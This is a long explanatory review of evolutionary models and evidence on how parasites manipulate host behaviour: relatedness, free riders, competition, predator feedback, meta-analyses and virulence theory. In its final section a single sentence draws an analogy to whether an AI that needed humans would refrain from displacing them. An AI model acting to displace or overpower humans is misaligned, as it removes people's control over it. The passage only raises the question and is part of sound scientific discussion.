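The limit of one half assumes that each unit of effort adds equally to the chance of transmission. If the chance instead rose with the square of effort, so that a little manipulation did almost nothing, a lone parasite with no passive transmission would do best to spend two thirds. If it rose with the square root, so that the first bit of effort did the most, the best share would be one third. Vickery and Poulin also found more manipulation in the first case and less in the second, and wrote that biologists needed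 data on how effort affects transmission in real parasites.

### Several parasites in one host

Most hosts carry more than one parasite, and a bird that eats a fish swallows all the larvae in it. Let *N* be the number of larvae and *X* their average effort. Their total effort is then *NX*, and each larva's fitness is

*W* = (1 − *x*)(*p*₀ + *bNX*)

where *x* is that larva's own effort. The best effort now depends on what the others do. Vickery and Poulin therefore looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), an effort that no rare alternative can beat once every parasite makes it.

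To find how much effort a larva should spend on manipulation, suppose a mutant gene makes it spend slightly more. The loss per unit of extra effort is the eggs the larva gives up, each of which had a chance of *p*₀ + *bNX* of reaching a bird.

The gain depends on how closely the larvae are related. Relatedness, *r*, measures how likely two larvae are to share a gene through common descent. It is 1 for clones, one half for full siblings and 0 for unrelated larvae. If one larva carries the mutant gene, each of the other *N* − 1 larvae also carries it with probability *r*, so the larvae's total effort rises on average by

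*R* = 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*

for each extra unit that the first larva spends. The chance of transmission rises by *bR*, and this benefits the 1 − *x* of reproduction that the larva has kept. At the ESS the gain equals the loss:

(1 − *x*)*bR* = *p*₀ + *bNX*

Every larva makes the same effort at the ESS, so *X* equals *x*. Substituting *x* for *X* and dividing by *b* gives

*R* − *Rx* = *p*₀/*b* + *Nx*

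and solving for *x* gives the stable effort, written *x*∗:

*x*∗ = (*R* − *p*₀/*b*)/(*R* + *N*)

For a lone larva, *N* and *R* are both 1, and the formula gives the earlier answer of 0.40. If four larvae with a relatedness of one third share the fish, *R* is 2 and each larva spends (2 − 0.2)/6, or 0.30. That is less than a lone larva spends, but their total effort is 1.2 instead of 0.4, which raises the chance that a bird eats the fish from 0.30 to 0.70. Each larva's fitness is 0.49, compared with 0.18 for a lone larva.

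Because relatedness cannot exceed 1, *R* is never larger than *N*, so the stable effort stays below one half however many parasites share the host. It falls to zero when *R* is no larger than *p*₀/*b*. Related parasites can therefore benefit from manipulation when a lone one would not. If *b* were only 0.08, a lone larva would do best to spend no effort, because each unit would raise its chance by less than the chance it had without manipulating. With the same *b*, four larvae with a relatedness of one third would each spend about 0.13.

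Poulin's prediction that parasites spend more on manipulation when fewer of them share a host need not hold for close relatives. Vickery and Poulin show that, without competition, each parasite's effort rises with the number sharing the host if *p*₀/*b* is greater than (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). With a relatedness of one third, the threshold is 0.5, and the example's ratio of 0.2 is below that. For clones the threshold is zero, so any passive transmission makes each clone spend more in a larger group.

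The formula also fails when it gives a probability above 1. By the formula, four clones in the example would each spend 0.475, giving the fish a 105 per cent chance of being eaten. They would gain nothing by spending more than 0.45 each, because at 0.45 a bird is already certain to eat the fish. Vickery and Poulin note that the problem cannot arise if *b* is less than (1 − *p*₀)/*N*, and their own graphs mostly use a *b* of 0.01.

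Vickery and Poulin had flukes in mind, which multiply asexually inside a snail, so several larvae in the next host may be clones. Thorny-headed worms and most tapeworms do not multiply this way, and those that share a host are usually unrelated. The model can apply even if parasites cannot tell how many others share their host, because selection can adjust their effort to the usual number.

### Free riders

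A parasite that puts no effort into manipulation can still benefit from the effort of others in its group. *Cooperation and conflict in host-manipulating parasites* (Brown, 1999) describes group manipulation as cooperation that is open to cheating.

Suppose the four larvae in the fish are unrelated. As a group they would do best to spend 0.45 each, giving each a fitness of 0.55. But if one larva spent nothing while the others still spent 0.45, the fish would have a 78 per cent chance of being eaten. The free rider would keep all its eggs and have a fitness of 0.78, while the other three would fall to 0.43. Genes for spending less would therefore spread. Spending would stop falling at 0.16 each, because a larva that spent even less would lose more in transmission than it saved in eggs. Each larva's fitness would then be 0.35, compared with 0.55 if all four had spent 0.45.

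Relatedness partly solves this problem. Four larvae with a relatedness of one third spend 0.30 each, but any one of them could raise its fitness from 0.49 to 0.55 by spending nothing while the others kept spending 0.30. By spending 0.30, it loses 0.06 and raises the fitness of each of the other three by about 0.105. Vickery and Poulin therefore call manipulation altruistic when other parasites exploit it. Such altruism can spread under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964, which counts a relative's gain in proportion to relatedness. Here one third of the others' total gain is about 0.105, more than the 0.06 the larva loses.

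Brown found that manipulation was suppressed but not eradicated when relatedness was minimal, and the same happens in the example. As the number of unrelated larvae grows, each one's effort shrinks towards zero, but their total effort rises from 0.4 for one larva towards 0.8 for a very large group. The fish's chance of being eaten rises from 0.30 to almost 0.50. A heavily infected host could therefore behave very differently from a healthy one even though each parasite in it contributes almost nothing.

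A free rider can also belong to a different species from the manipulators, and then it shares no genes with them through recent descent. Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation*, write that manipulative parasites regularly share hosts with members of their own and other species, but that biologists know little about how these parasites affect one another.

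The lancet fluke doesn't seem to fit the model, because one larva in the ant's head gives up all its reproduction while the larvae in the gaster give up none. Vickery and Poulin suggest that the model may still apply if chance decides which larva ends up in the head. In an ant with 50 larvae, each would then start with a 2 per cent risk of losing all its reproduction, which is the same average loss as if each had given up 2 per cent. The sacrifice makes most sense if the larvae are clones, which is likely given how ants become infected, but Vickery and Poulin wrote that genetic data had yet to confirm it.

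### Competition inside the host

Parasites that share a host also share its food. Larvae in crowded hosts can grow less and later produce fewer eggs, which makes reaching the next host less valuable. Vickery and Poulin added this to the fitness formula:

*W* = (1 − *x* − *N*/*K*)(*p*₀ + *bNX*)

*K* sets how many parasites the host can support. Crowding costs each parasite a share *N*/*K* of its reproduction, so if *K* is 10, four larvae lose 40 per cent before they spend anything on manipulation. The same steps as before give

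*x*∗ = (*R*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *p*₀/*b*)/(*R* + *N*)

For four larvae with a relatedness of one third, the stable effort falls from 0.30 to (1.2 − 0.2)/6, or about 0.17. The table extends the example to other numbers of larvae.

| Larvae in the fish | Effort each, no competition | Chance a bird eats the fish | Effort each, *K* = 10 | Chance a bird eats the fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
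| 2 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each extra larva makes the fish easier to catch if the larvae don't compete. But if they do, a fish with four larvae is in more danger than one with six, because each of the six puts so little effort into manipulation. When there are about ten, competing larvae stop manipulating the fish.

Vickery and Poulin's rule that competition reduces effort by the proportion *N*/*K* is exact only when *p*₀ is zero, a condition given in the paper's appendix. Here the rule gives a cut of 40 per cent, but effort falls from 0.30 to 0.17, or about 44 per cent. Competition lowers the stable effort by the same amount, in this case 0.13, whatever the passive transmission. Passive transmission makes the effort without competition smaller, so that amount is a larger share of it. With no passive transmission,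 effort would fall from 0.33 to 0.20, which is exactly 40 per cent.

The size of the effect also depends on how the parasites compete. In another version of the model, they divide a fixed supply of resources equally, and each of the four larvae would spend only 0.05.

More importantly, competition reduces effort only if crowding and manipulation draw on the same budget. If crowding instead removes a fixed percentage of whatever reproduction the parasite has left, the fitness formula becomes

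*W* = (1 − *x*)(1 − *N*/*K*)(*p*₀ + *bNX*)

Crowding now multiplies every parasite's fitness by the same factor, whatever its effort, so the best effort does not change. Vickery and Poulin also analysed this version and found no effect of competition on effort, although they write in their discussion that competition lowers effort in every variant. Which version is right depends on the biology. If crowding only makes larvae smaller, and manipulation reduces each larva's egg output by a fixed percentage, competition should not matter. If manipulation takes a fixed amount of material that a small larva can hardly spare, competition should reduce effort.

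### When predators and prey respond

Vickery and Poulin treat passive transmission as constant. In nature it depends on how many predators there are, and a parasite that feeds more prey to predators can change the size of both populations. Oliver (2024) modelled this feedback in *The Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Parasites that Manipulate their Hosts* and published the analysis with Alex Best the same year. The model builds on earlier work by Andy Fenton and Sean Rands.

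In the model, infected predators release spores, which stand for any stage of the parasite that lives outside a host. Prey swallow the spores and become infected, and predators catch the parasite by eating infected prey. Manipulation multiplies the rate at which predators eat infected prey by a factor φ, which ranges from 1 (no manipulation) to 2. A parasite that manipulates more produces fewer spores. At φ = 1.5 it releases spores at a rate of 0.6, and raising φ by 0.1 lowers that rate by about 0.03.

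Oliver cites experiments in which manipulation reduced the parasite's growth and spore production. But *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* notes that models usually assume manipulation takes energy, though nobody had measured this directly.

Oliver used an invasion analysis to find where evolution would lead. The analysis starts with a population in which every parasite has the same φ, and lets the numbers of predators and prey settle. It then adds a few mutant parasites with a slightly different φ, too few to affect anyone else, and tests whether they increase under the conditions the resident parasites have created. If they do, they may replace the residents, the predators and prey settle at new numbers, and the test is repeated with new mutants. Evolution can stop at a value of φ that successive mutants lead towards and that no mutant with a slightly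 different φ can invade, which biologists call a continuously stable strategy.

When the populations are steady, the mutants increase if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the number of spores that an infected predator releases in its lifetime
- the number of prey that each spore infects on average
- the chance that an infected prey animal passes the parasite to an uninfected predator

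Making more spores raises the first quantity, while manipulation raises the third. How much manipulation helps depends on how dangerous life already is for the prey. Suppose predators eat unmanipulated prey at a rate *v*, manipulation multiplies that rate by φ, and infected prey die of other causes at a rate *m*. The chance that a predator eats an infected animal before something else kills it is then φ*v*/(*m* + φ*v*).

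Let *m* be 1. If predators are scarce and *v* is 0.2, doubling φ from 1 to 2 raises this chance from 17 to 29 per cent, an increase of about 70 per cent. If predators are common and *v* is 5, the chance rises only from 83 to 91 per cent. A parasite that had to give up a fifth of its spores to double φ would gain in the first case and lose in the second.

Oliver found that parasites evolve strong manipulation only where predation is relatively low and susceptible prey are plentiful. Oliver's explanation is that plentiful prey pick up enough spores without the parasite making more, so the parasite can put effort into getting from prey to predator. The condition above suggests that low predation matters more directly. When populations are steady, the number of susceptible prey multiplies the success of mutant and resident parasites by the same factor, so it favours neither. Strong manipulation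 probably occurs with plentiful prey in these results mainly because prey are plentiful where predators are few.

The feedback can reverse predictions that hold when everything else stays the same. Poulin expected more manipulation where infected hosts die sooner, and the formula gives the same result when *v* is fixed, since a larger *m* makes manipulation more useful. But when Oliver raised the death rate of prey in a steady population, the predator population grew and manipulation declined, because the increase in predation outweighed the direct effect of shorter lives.

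Predator and prey numbers do not always settle, and in parts of the model they rise and fall in cycles. In those cases, Oliver had to follow the mutants through a whole cycle to check whether they had increased by the end, since they might do well at one point and badly at another. A higher birth rate among prey led to the evolution of more manipulation while populations were steady, but less once they began to cycle. Predators were most numerous when prey were scarcest, and at those times infected prey would probably be eaten anyway, while spores had trouble finding a host.

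Real predators need time to catch and eat each animal, which limits how many they can kill when prey are abundant. When Oliver added this limit to the model, parasites evolved more manipulation, as expected if each infected animal was less likely to be eaten without it. Populations also cycled more often. At the low points there were sometimes almost no infected animals, so chance could have wiped out the parasite.

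Fenton and Rands had already found that manipulation can cause such cycles. Selection does not prevent this, because whether a parasite can invade depends only on how it compares with other parasites. A parasite that manipulates more can replace its rivals even if the resulting cycles raise the risk that they all die out. Oliver notes that this risk is hard to reconcile with how common manipulative parasites are in nature.

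In Oliver's model, parasites can only make their hosts easier to catch, and they can do so from the moment of infection. Real parasites may need time to develop first, like the worm whose shrimp host hides until the worm is infective. Oliver describes a model by de Vries and van Langevelde that includes this delay. In that model, the parasite benefits more from hiding its host during development when predators are numerous, and more from exposing it afterward when predators are few.

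### Predators that are dead ends

Oliver's model has one kind of predator, and the parasite can breed in it. Many real hosts also have predators in which the parasite dies. Seppälä and Jokela (2008), in *Host manipulation as a parasite transmission strategy*, examined whether manipulation can still be an adaptation when such predators also benefit from the manipulation.

A simple calculation shows when it can. Suppose that the right predators eat a host at a rate *h*, dead-end predators eat it at a rate *w*, and it dies of other causes at a rate *m*. The parasite's chance of transmission is *h*/(*h* + *w* + *m*). Now suppose that manipulation multiplies the danger from the right predators by *H* and the danger from the dead ends by *D*. The chance of transmission rises if

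(*H* − 1)*m* > (*D* − *H*)*w*

Manipulation that raises the danger from both kinds of predator by the same factor, so that *H* equals *D*, therefore still helps the parasite as long as some hosts would otherwise die of other causes. It helps because more hosts are eaten before those causes kill them. If *h* is 1, *w* is 2 and *m* is 7, the chance of transmission is 10 per cent. Doubling the danger from both kinds of predator raises it to 15 per cent. Doubling the danger from the right predators while tripling it from dead-end predators still raises it from 10 to 13 per cent.

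If predators eat every host sooner or later, *m* is zero, and a parasite gains nothing from manipulation that raises the danger from all predators by the same factor. With the same *h* and *w*, its chance of reaching the right predator is 33 per cent with or without such manipulation. That chance falls to 25 per cent if manipulation triples the danger from dead-end predators but only doubles the danger from the right ones. Parasites in these hosts benefit only from manipulation that favours the right predator, as when a worm that matures in ducks makes its shrimp host move to the surface.

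Dead ends can also lower the best effort without reducing it to zero. In Vickery and Poulin's model, *b* measures how much effort raises the chance of reaching the right predator, so *b* falls if manipulation also causes the wrong predators to eat more hosts. If dead ends cut *b* from 0.5 to 0.2 in the first example, and *p*₀ stayed at 0.1, a lone larva's best effort would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

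*Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators* describes an experiment on the thorny-headed worm *Acanthocephalus lucii*, which develops in isopods (small crustaceans) and matures in perch. The worm changes the isopods' colour and hiding behaviour. Infected isopods were easier prey than uninfected ones for both perch and dragonfly larvae, in which the worm dies, but the increase was larger for perch. In the terms used above, *H* was larger than *D*, so manipulation would improve the worm's chances no matter how many dragonfly larvae there were.

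## How well the models fit the evidence

The models predict strong manipulation where parasites would seldom reach the next host without it, where infected hosts die soon, and where the parasites sharing a host are close relatives. They also assume that manipulating a host reduces the parasite's own reproduction. Few experiments have tested the predictions or the assumption. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, found that reviews and theoretical papers had multiplied much faster than empirical studies over the previous decade. Researchers were also infecting animals experimentally less often and confirming a benefit to the parasite in a smaller share of cases.

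### How much infection changes a host

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2026). It combined 1,635 observations from 207 studies of parasitic worms that reach their next host when it eats their current one. The studies covered 82 kinds of worm and 80 kinds of host, and all compared infected animals with uninfected ones.

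One study might record how deep shrimp swim, and another how soon a fish feeds again after a fright. To put such results on one scale, Hafer-Hahmann converted them to Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the averages of the infected and uninfected animals, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in a group vary. For example, if uninfected shrimp average 20 minutes of each hour near the surface, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and infected shrimp average 27 minutes, *d* is 0.7. She made *d* positive if the change would probably make the host easier to catch and negative if harder.

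She included any change that could plausibly affect transmission, whether or not it had evolved for that purpose. Her figures therefore show how far infection pushes hosts towards danger, including through side effects of illness.

| Parasites in the host | Observations | Studies | Average *d* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | 278 | 49 | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
| Becoming infective | 75 | 16 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 |
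| Mature | 1,177 | 196 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| Immature and mature together | 104 | 11 | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 |

If both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.72 means that a random infected host is more exposed than a random uninfected one about 69 per cent of the time. For immature parasites the figure is 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Hafer-Hahmann's overall average of 0.46 equals the unweighted average of the four rows, so 75 observations of worms in transition count as much as 1,177 of mature ones. The figure for mature worms is therefore more informative.

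The result for immature worms goes against a model by Geoff Parker and colleagues, cited by Hafer-Hahmann, which predicted that protecting a host early on should evolve more easily than exposing it later. Some worms do protect their hosts, such as those whose shrimp hide until the worm is infective. The pairing of host and parasite accounted for 19 per cent of the variation among immature worms, compared with 1.5 per cent among mature ones, so early protection may occur mainly in certain pairs.

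Infected hosts stood out more when researchers exposed them to the right predator, or to a general sign of danger (*d* = 0.63), than when there was no predator (0.29). The figure was 0.47 for predators in which the worm would die. The ranges overlap too much to show whether worms generally steer hosts towards the right predator. Individual cases differ. *How cunning is the puppet-master* cites trout whose eye flukes alter their responses to birds, in which the flukes mature, but not to predatory fish. The same work found that sticklebacks carrying the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* appeared fearless in general.

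Only 74 of the observations measured predation directly. In these, mature worms had an average *d* of 1.04, ranging from 0.31 to 1.82. Hafer-Hahmann concludes that behaviour may often be a reliable stand-in for predation, since the two have similar averages. But the range is very wide, and similar averages do not show that a given change in behaviour gets a given host eaten.

A different meta-analysis supports the basic claim. Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues (2022), in *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions*, pooled 154 studies of how infected animals and plants fare with predators, competitors and other species, excluding studies that used a proxy for predation. Across all parasites, infection made no difference on average, but hosts fared worse with predators when their parasites spread by predation. The two analyses probably share some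 studies, because both drew on an earlier analysis of thorny-headed worms.

### Small studies and natural infections

Hafer-Hahmann also found strong signs of publication bias. If journals and authors favour small studies that find the expected effect, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. In her data, *d* rose by about 1.45 for each unit of standard error, the usual measure of a result's imprecision. At that rate, *d* would be about 0.25 higher in a study with 20 infected and 20 uninfected animals than in one with 100 of each. For immature worms the slope was reversed, with less precise studies showing more protection, again the effect researchers expected.

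Part of the slope comes from the formula for the standard error, which includes *d*. This part is small, because with 20 animals in each group, raising *d* from 0 to 1 raises the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.34. Researchers may also use fewer animals when they expect a dramatic effect, which would produce a slope without any bias. Hasik and colleagues found no publication bias in their data.

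Hafer-Hahmann included the standard error in her models to allow for the bias. But the averages in the table probably describe a study of typical precision, because that is her software's default. If so, a very large study would find less than 0.72.

Experimental infections also had weaker effects than natural ones. For mature worms, *d* averaged 0.47 in animals infected by researchers and 0.85 in animals infected in the wild. The killifish studies showed the same drop. Wild-caught animals may have been bolder before infection or carried other parasites, which could inflate the difference. Laboratory infections may also be lighter or shorter than natural ones. Mature worms have an effect in both cases, but it may be only moderate.

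### What predicts strong manipulation

Hafer-Hahmann then tested whether ecology explains why some worms alter their hosts more than others. She added possible explanations to her model one at a time and checked whether each improved its predictions of data it had not been fitted to. These explanations included the host's size, lifespan and place in the food chain, the habitat, the type of next host, the worm's position in the host's body and its adult size.

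None of the factors clearly improved the model. The type of next host came closest. Worms that mature in birds changed their hosts the most, followed by those that mature in fish, then those that mature in mammals and other land vertebrates. But the slight gain from adding this factor disappeared when she excluded outliers. Researchers have also studied worms of water birds unusually closely.

This counts against any simple version of the theory in which a species' general exposure to predators largely determines how much its parasites manipulate it. It is weaker evidence against the models themselves, which concern the rate at which predators eat a particular population. A species' average lifespan or size is a poor guide to how many perch live in one lake. In Oliver's model, predator numbers can also rise and fall in cycles, so a single figure could not describe predation on even one population.

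A closer test compares populations of one species. Hafer-Hahmann knew of only one such test, in which Marion Fayard and colleagues studied shrimp infected with a thorny-headed worm that matures in fish. The worms manipulated their hosts less where the total weight of fish was greater, which agrees with the models, but this was only a tendency.

Cohen's *d* also measures something different from the effort that the models predict. In Vickery and Poulin's simplest model, a lone parasite's best effort is (1 − *p*₀/*b*)/2. Multiplying by *b* shows how much that effort raises the chance of transmission:

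*b* × (1 − *p*₀/*b*)/2 = (*b* − *p*₀)/2

If passive transmission *p*₀ is 0.1 and efficiency *b* is 0.5, manipulation adds 0.20 to the chance of transmission. Doubling *p*₀ reduces this gain to 0.15, but raising *b* to 0.8 with *p*₀ still at 0.1 increases it to 0.35. A fluke on a fish's brain and a tapeworm in a stickleback's body cavity could easily differ that much in efficiency. Such differences could hide the effect of predators in a comparison across species, even if every species behaved as the model predicts.

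Biologists also tend to study parasites whose hosts behave strangely, so the sample probably includes few species in which manipulation never evolved. Those species are needed to test the models' prediction that some parasites should put no effort into manipulation.

Hafer-Hahmann used the worms' adult size as a proxy for their fitness. If manipulation uses up resources, strong manipulators might be smaller. She found no clear relationship, but the trade-off is predicted among worms of the same species. Size differences between species could hide it, since a tapeworm can grow many times larger than a fluke regardless of how much either manipulated its previous host.

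The worms' evolutionary relationships explained less than 1 per cent of the variation among mature worms. This fits the view that manipulation has evolved many times in unrelated groups, which is one of Poulin's conditions for calling it an adaptation. However, about 82 per cent of the variation remained unexplained, which makes a weak influence hard to detect.

### What manipulation costs the parasite

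A more direct way to test whether manipulation has a downside for the parasite is to breed parasites that manipulate more and see what else changes. Hafer-Hahmann (2019) did this in *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, which lives in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, before it infects a stickleback. The worm makes the copepod less active until the worm is ready to infect a fish, and more active after that. Over three generations, Hafer-Hahmann selected some worms for strong manipulation and others for weak manipulation.

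Manipulation responded to selection, so the worms inherit at least some of the differences in how they affect their hosts. The experiment showed no obvious disadvantage to manipulation. This fits the models poorly, because they need a disadvantage to explain why manipulation stops short of the maximum. But three generations in a laboratory may not reveal a small one, especially if it appears only when food is short.

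Other work suggests that parasites give up some growth to manipulate their hosts. Maure and colleagues describe experiments by Nathalie Franceschi and colleagues on shrimp infected with the thorny-headed worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis*. Worms that became infective quickly did not change the shrimp's escape behaviour, while slower worms changed it as soon as they were infective. Differences in food alone would not easily produce this pattern, because a worm in a well-fed shrimp could grow fast and manipulate strongly. The worms may have been unable to do both, although slow development might also just give changes more time to build up in the shrimp.

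Biologists have also disagreed about which costs to count. In a 2005 review, Frédéric Thomas and colleagues doubted that manipulation is very costly, at least when it needs few special chemicals. In *The true cost of host manipulation by parasites* (2005), Poulin, Fredensborg and colleagues replied that Thomas's group had considered only energy. Even a parasite that spends no energy on manipulation bears a cost if the behaviour, or the place from which it acts, makes it more likely to die.

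The best evidence for the models comes from flukes in which some larvae manipulate the host and others of the same species benefit without doing so. *Microphallus papillorobustus* lives in a shrimp-like crustacean and matures in water birds. Larvae in the crustacean's head region make it swim towards light, while larvae in the abdomen do not. The host's immune system kills about 17 per cent of the larvae in the head region and less than 1 per cent of those in the abdomen. In the models' terms, settling in the head reduces a larva's expected reproduction by roughly 16 per cent.

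Two other flukes form cysts in the foot of a New Zealand cockle and mature in oystercatchers. Cysts near the tip of the foot stop the cockle from burrowing, and oystercatchers are five to seven times as likely to eat a cockle stranded on the surface as a buried one. Larvae at the base of the foot benefit too, because the birds swallow everything. But a fish also bites the tips off stranded cockles' feet, and the flukes it swallows die. According to field estimates, almost a fifth of the larvae are lost this way, all of them from near the tip.

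Poulin and colleagues accept that the energy needed may often be trivial, so the two sides disagree more about what "cost" should mean than about the facts. The models measure cost as lost reproduction, which supports Poulin's usage, because a larva that dies cannot reproduce. His examples do not show that large costs are typical, because he chose them for having non-manipulating larvae to compare against, and most species offer no such comparison.

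### Energy left to the host

A parasite may also have to leave its host enough energy to carry out the changed behaviour. Maure and colleagues argue that biologists had largely overlooked this requirement. A caterpillar that thrashes its head to defend wasp cocoons burns energy that the wasp larvae could have taken for themselves. An ant clamped to a blade of grass burns little, although it misses chances to feed.

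The main evidence comes from the ladybird that guards a wasp cocoon. The wasp larva stops feeding on the beetle before the guarding begins, so it cannot take more food or give any back later. Wasps that were guarded for longer had fewer eggs, and guarding time accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in egg number after the researchers corrected for the size of both insects and other differences. This is a correlation, but it is what a trade-off would predict. In 2013 Maure and colleagues knew of no other case that supported their idea.

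Hosts that keep feeding could replace some of the energy they use. Some worms that parasitise water birds also increase the fat and glycogen, a stored sugar, in the crustaceans they infect. Maure and colleagues suggest that these reserves could supply energy for the altered behaviour.

If they are right, the effort *x* in the models should include food that the parasite leaves uneaten, even when the chemical that changes the behaviour takes almost nothing to make. How much the parasite gives up would then depend on what the host has to do. Calming a copepod, as a young *Schistocephalus* does, might even save energy, which could be one reason why selection for manipulation had no obvious downside for the parasite.

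### Relatives in the ant

The lancet fluke is an obvious test of the models' predictions about relatives, because the larva in the ant's head dies while those in the abdomen can go on to breed. In 2005 Poulin and colleagues called the idea that these larvae are clones "purely speculative". At the time, nobody had studied how closely related flukes sharing a host are in any species known to change its host's behaviour.

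In 2020 Charles Criscione, Bradley van Paridon and colleagues compared the genes of the fluke in an ant's brain with those of the flukes in its abdomen. They found that clones do enter ants together, according to the American Society of Parasitologists' *ASP members find role for kin selection in manipulation*. Cameron Goater, one of the researchers, said in the University of Lethbridge's *Parasitic worm manipulating ants into zombie-like behaviour* that the brain and abdominal flukes "tend to be perfect clones". This is slightly simplified, since an ant can hold more than one clonal line, but clones were much more common in these ants than in the hosts of other flukes.

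Under Hamilton's rule, a larva's sacrifice can spread even if a few of the other larvae in the ant are unrelated to it. Suppose an ant holds 50 larvae and biting only doubles the chance that a sheep eats it. If no larva enters the brain, each has a chance *p*₀ of reaching a sheep. If one enters, it loses its own *p*₀, and each of the other 49 gains *p*₀. The sacrifice can spread if 49*r* is greater than 1, so the average relatedness *r* needs to be only about 0.02.

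That calculation assumes that no other larva would take the dead one's place. If another would, a larva could stay in the gaster without reducing its chance of transmission, and its companion would die instead. Selection would then favour staying in the gaster unless the two were clones, in which case it would not matter which died. The high proportion of clones therefore matters more if several larvae could fill the role. The genetic data do not show how one larva rather than another ends up in the brain.

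Biologists do not yet know how often relatedness supports manipulation in other species. Criscione (2022) notes that data on how clones are distributed among hosts remain scarce, although there are an estimated 69,000 species of digeneans, the group that includes the lancet fluke.

The cockle flukes are harder to reconcile with the models. Poulin and colleagues think clones rarely end up in the same cockle because the larvae disperse in the sea. For 20 unrelated larvae, Vickery and Poulin's formula puts each larva's stable effort at no more than 1/21, about 5 per cent. Yet about 65 per cent of larvae settle near the tip of the foot, where fish kill almost a fifth of all larvae.

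The formula may underestimate effort here because it assumes that each larva adds equally to the effect. One cyst in a cockle's foot probably has little effect, but many together stop the cockle burrowing. Vickery and Poulin found more manipulation when the first bit of effort achieves little. Larvae might also settle near the tip of the foot for other reasons, such as easier access or more room to form cysts.

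### Parasites that need opposite things

Vickery and Poulin's models add up the efforts of all the parasites in a host. This makes sense if the parasites all benefit from the same outcome, but often they do not. If a mature worm gets its host eaten, any immature worm in that host dies too.

In *When parasites disagree*, Nina Hafer (now Hafer-Hahmann) and Manfred Milinski created this conflict by exposing copepods to *Schistocephalus* on the first day, a week later or on both days. For comparison, they gave others two worms at once. Two worms of the same age strengthened each other's effect. When the ages differed, the older, infective worm completely suppressed the younger one's calming effect. Adding more young worms did not change this.

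Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, repeated the test with two unrelated species, the tapeworm and a roundworm called *Camallanus lacustris*. Both infect a copepod first and then a fish. An infective roundworm completely suppressed the effect of a young worm of either species. An infective tapeworm only partly suppressed the effect of a young roundworm, so the copepod's activity was intermediate. If the worms' opposing efforts simply added up, we would expect roughly this intermediate result, but not complete suppression.

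Complete suppression is also surprising because the young worm has more to lose. It dies if the copepod gets eaten, while the infective worm would only have to wait if the copepod survived. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* suggests that the older worm may have the advantage because it arrived first. The older worm was also larger in these experiments, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. Size alone doesn't seem to decide the outcome between tapeworms, since several young ones together could not resist an infective one.

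Sticklebacks, by contrast, took even more risks when they carried one infective and one immature tapeworm than when they carried an infective worm alone. Hunger could again be the cause, and an immature worm may be unable to avoid making its host hungry, even when the resulting risks threaten its own survival.

Conflicts also arise between worms that need different predators. Shrimp infected with two thorny-headed worms, one that matures in fish and one that matures in birds, stay at an intermediate depth but react to light like shrimp that carry only the fish worm. These shrimp had caught their infections in the wild, which makes the comparison less certain. In another crustacean, animals that naturally carried more parasitic roundworms showed less of the reckless behaviour caused by *Microphallus*. That would suit the roundworms, which die if a bird eats their host. But the recklessness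 did not increase when researchers removed the roundworms, or decrease when they put roundworms back.

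## Whether needing a host leads a parasite to spare it

A young tapeworm in a copepod needs its host alive, but an older worm in the same copepod can expose both the host and the young worm to a predatory fish. Such cases fit poorly with the common belief that a parasite that needs its host will evolve to do it little harm. The argument that an AI that needed humans would not displace them rests on a similar expectation.

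Biologists once held a strong version of this belief. The pathologist Theobald Smith argued that selection removes very harmful strains because they kill the hosts they spread from. His theory was more complex than most retellings, according to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, but his best-known claim was that parasites always become harmless given enough time. Biologists challenged that claim in the early 1980s. *Death is overrated* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with the theory that replaced it. Under their theory, parasites that harm their hosts can also spread faster, so selection may favour some harm.

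### The best amount of harm

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, usually measured as added host mortality. The theory measures a parasite's success by *R*₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is uninfected and susceptible. Day (2001), in *Parasite Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Virulence*, gives the standard formula for a parasite that passes between hosts other than from parent to young, with only one strain in each host:

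*R*₀ = *bS*/(*u* + *v* + *c*)

- *b* is the transmission rate. (In the models of manipulation, *b* stood for something else, the efficiency of manipulation.)
- *S* is the number of susceptible hosts.
- *u* is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
- *v* is the extra death rate that the parasite causes, its virulence.
- *c* is the rate at which hosts clear the infection.

The numerator is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, so an infection lasts 1/(*u* + *v* + *c*) days on average. If *v* only shortened infections, the best virulence for the parasite would be zero, as Smith's argument implies. But a parasite that multiplies faster often spreads faster and does more damage, so *b* may rise with *v*.

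Suppose *b* rises with the square root of *v*. Let *u* be 0.01 a day and *c* be 0.03, and choose units so that *bS* equals √*v*.

| Virulence *v* (per day) | New infections per day | Days an infection lasts | *R*₀ | Infected hosts the parasite kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 23.5 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 | 80% |

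The best virulence is 0.04, which is *u* + *c*. When transmission rises with the square root of virulence, a very small increase in *v* raises transmission by a proportion of 1/(2*v*) per unit of extra virulence, and raises the rate at which infections end by a proportion of 1/(*u* + *v* + *c*). Day explains that these two proportions must be equal at the optimum, which gives *v* = *u* + *c*.

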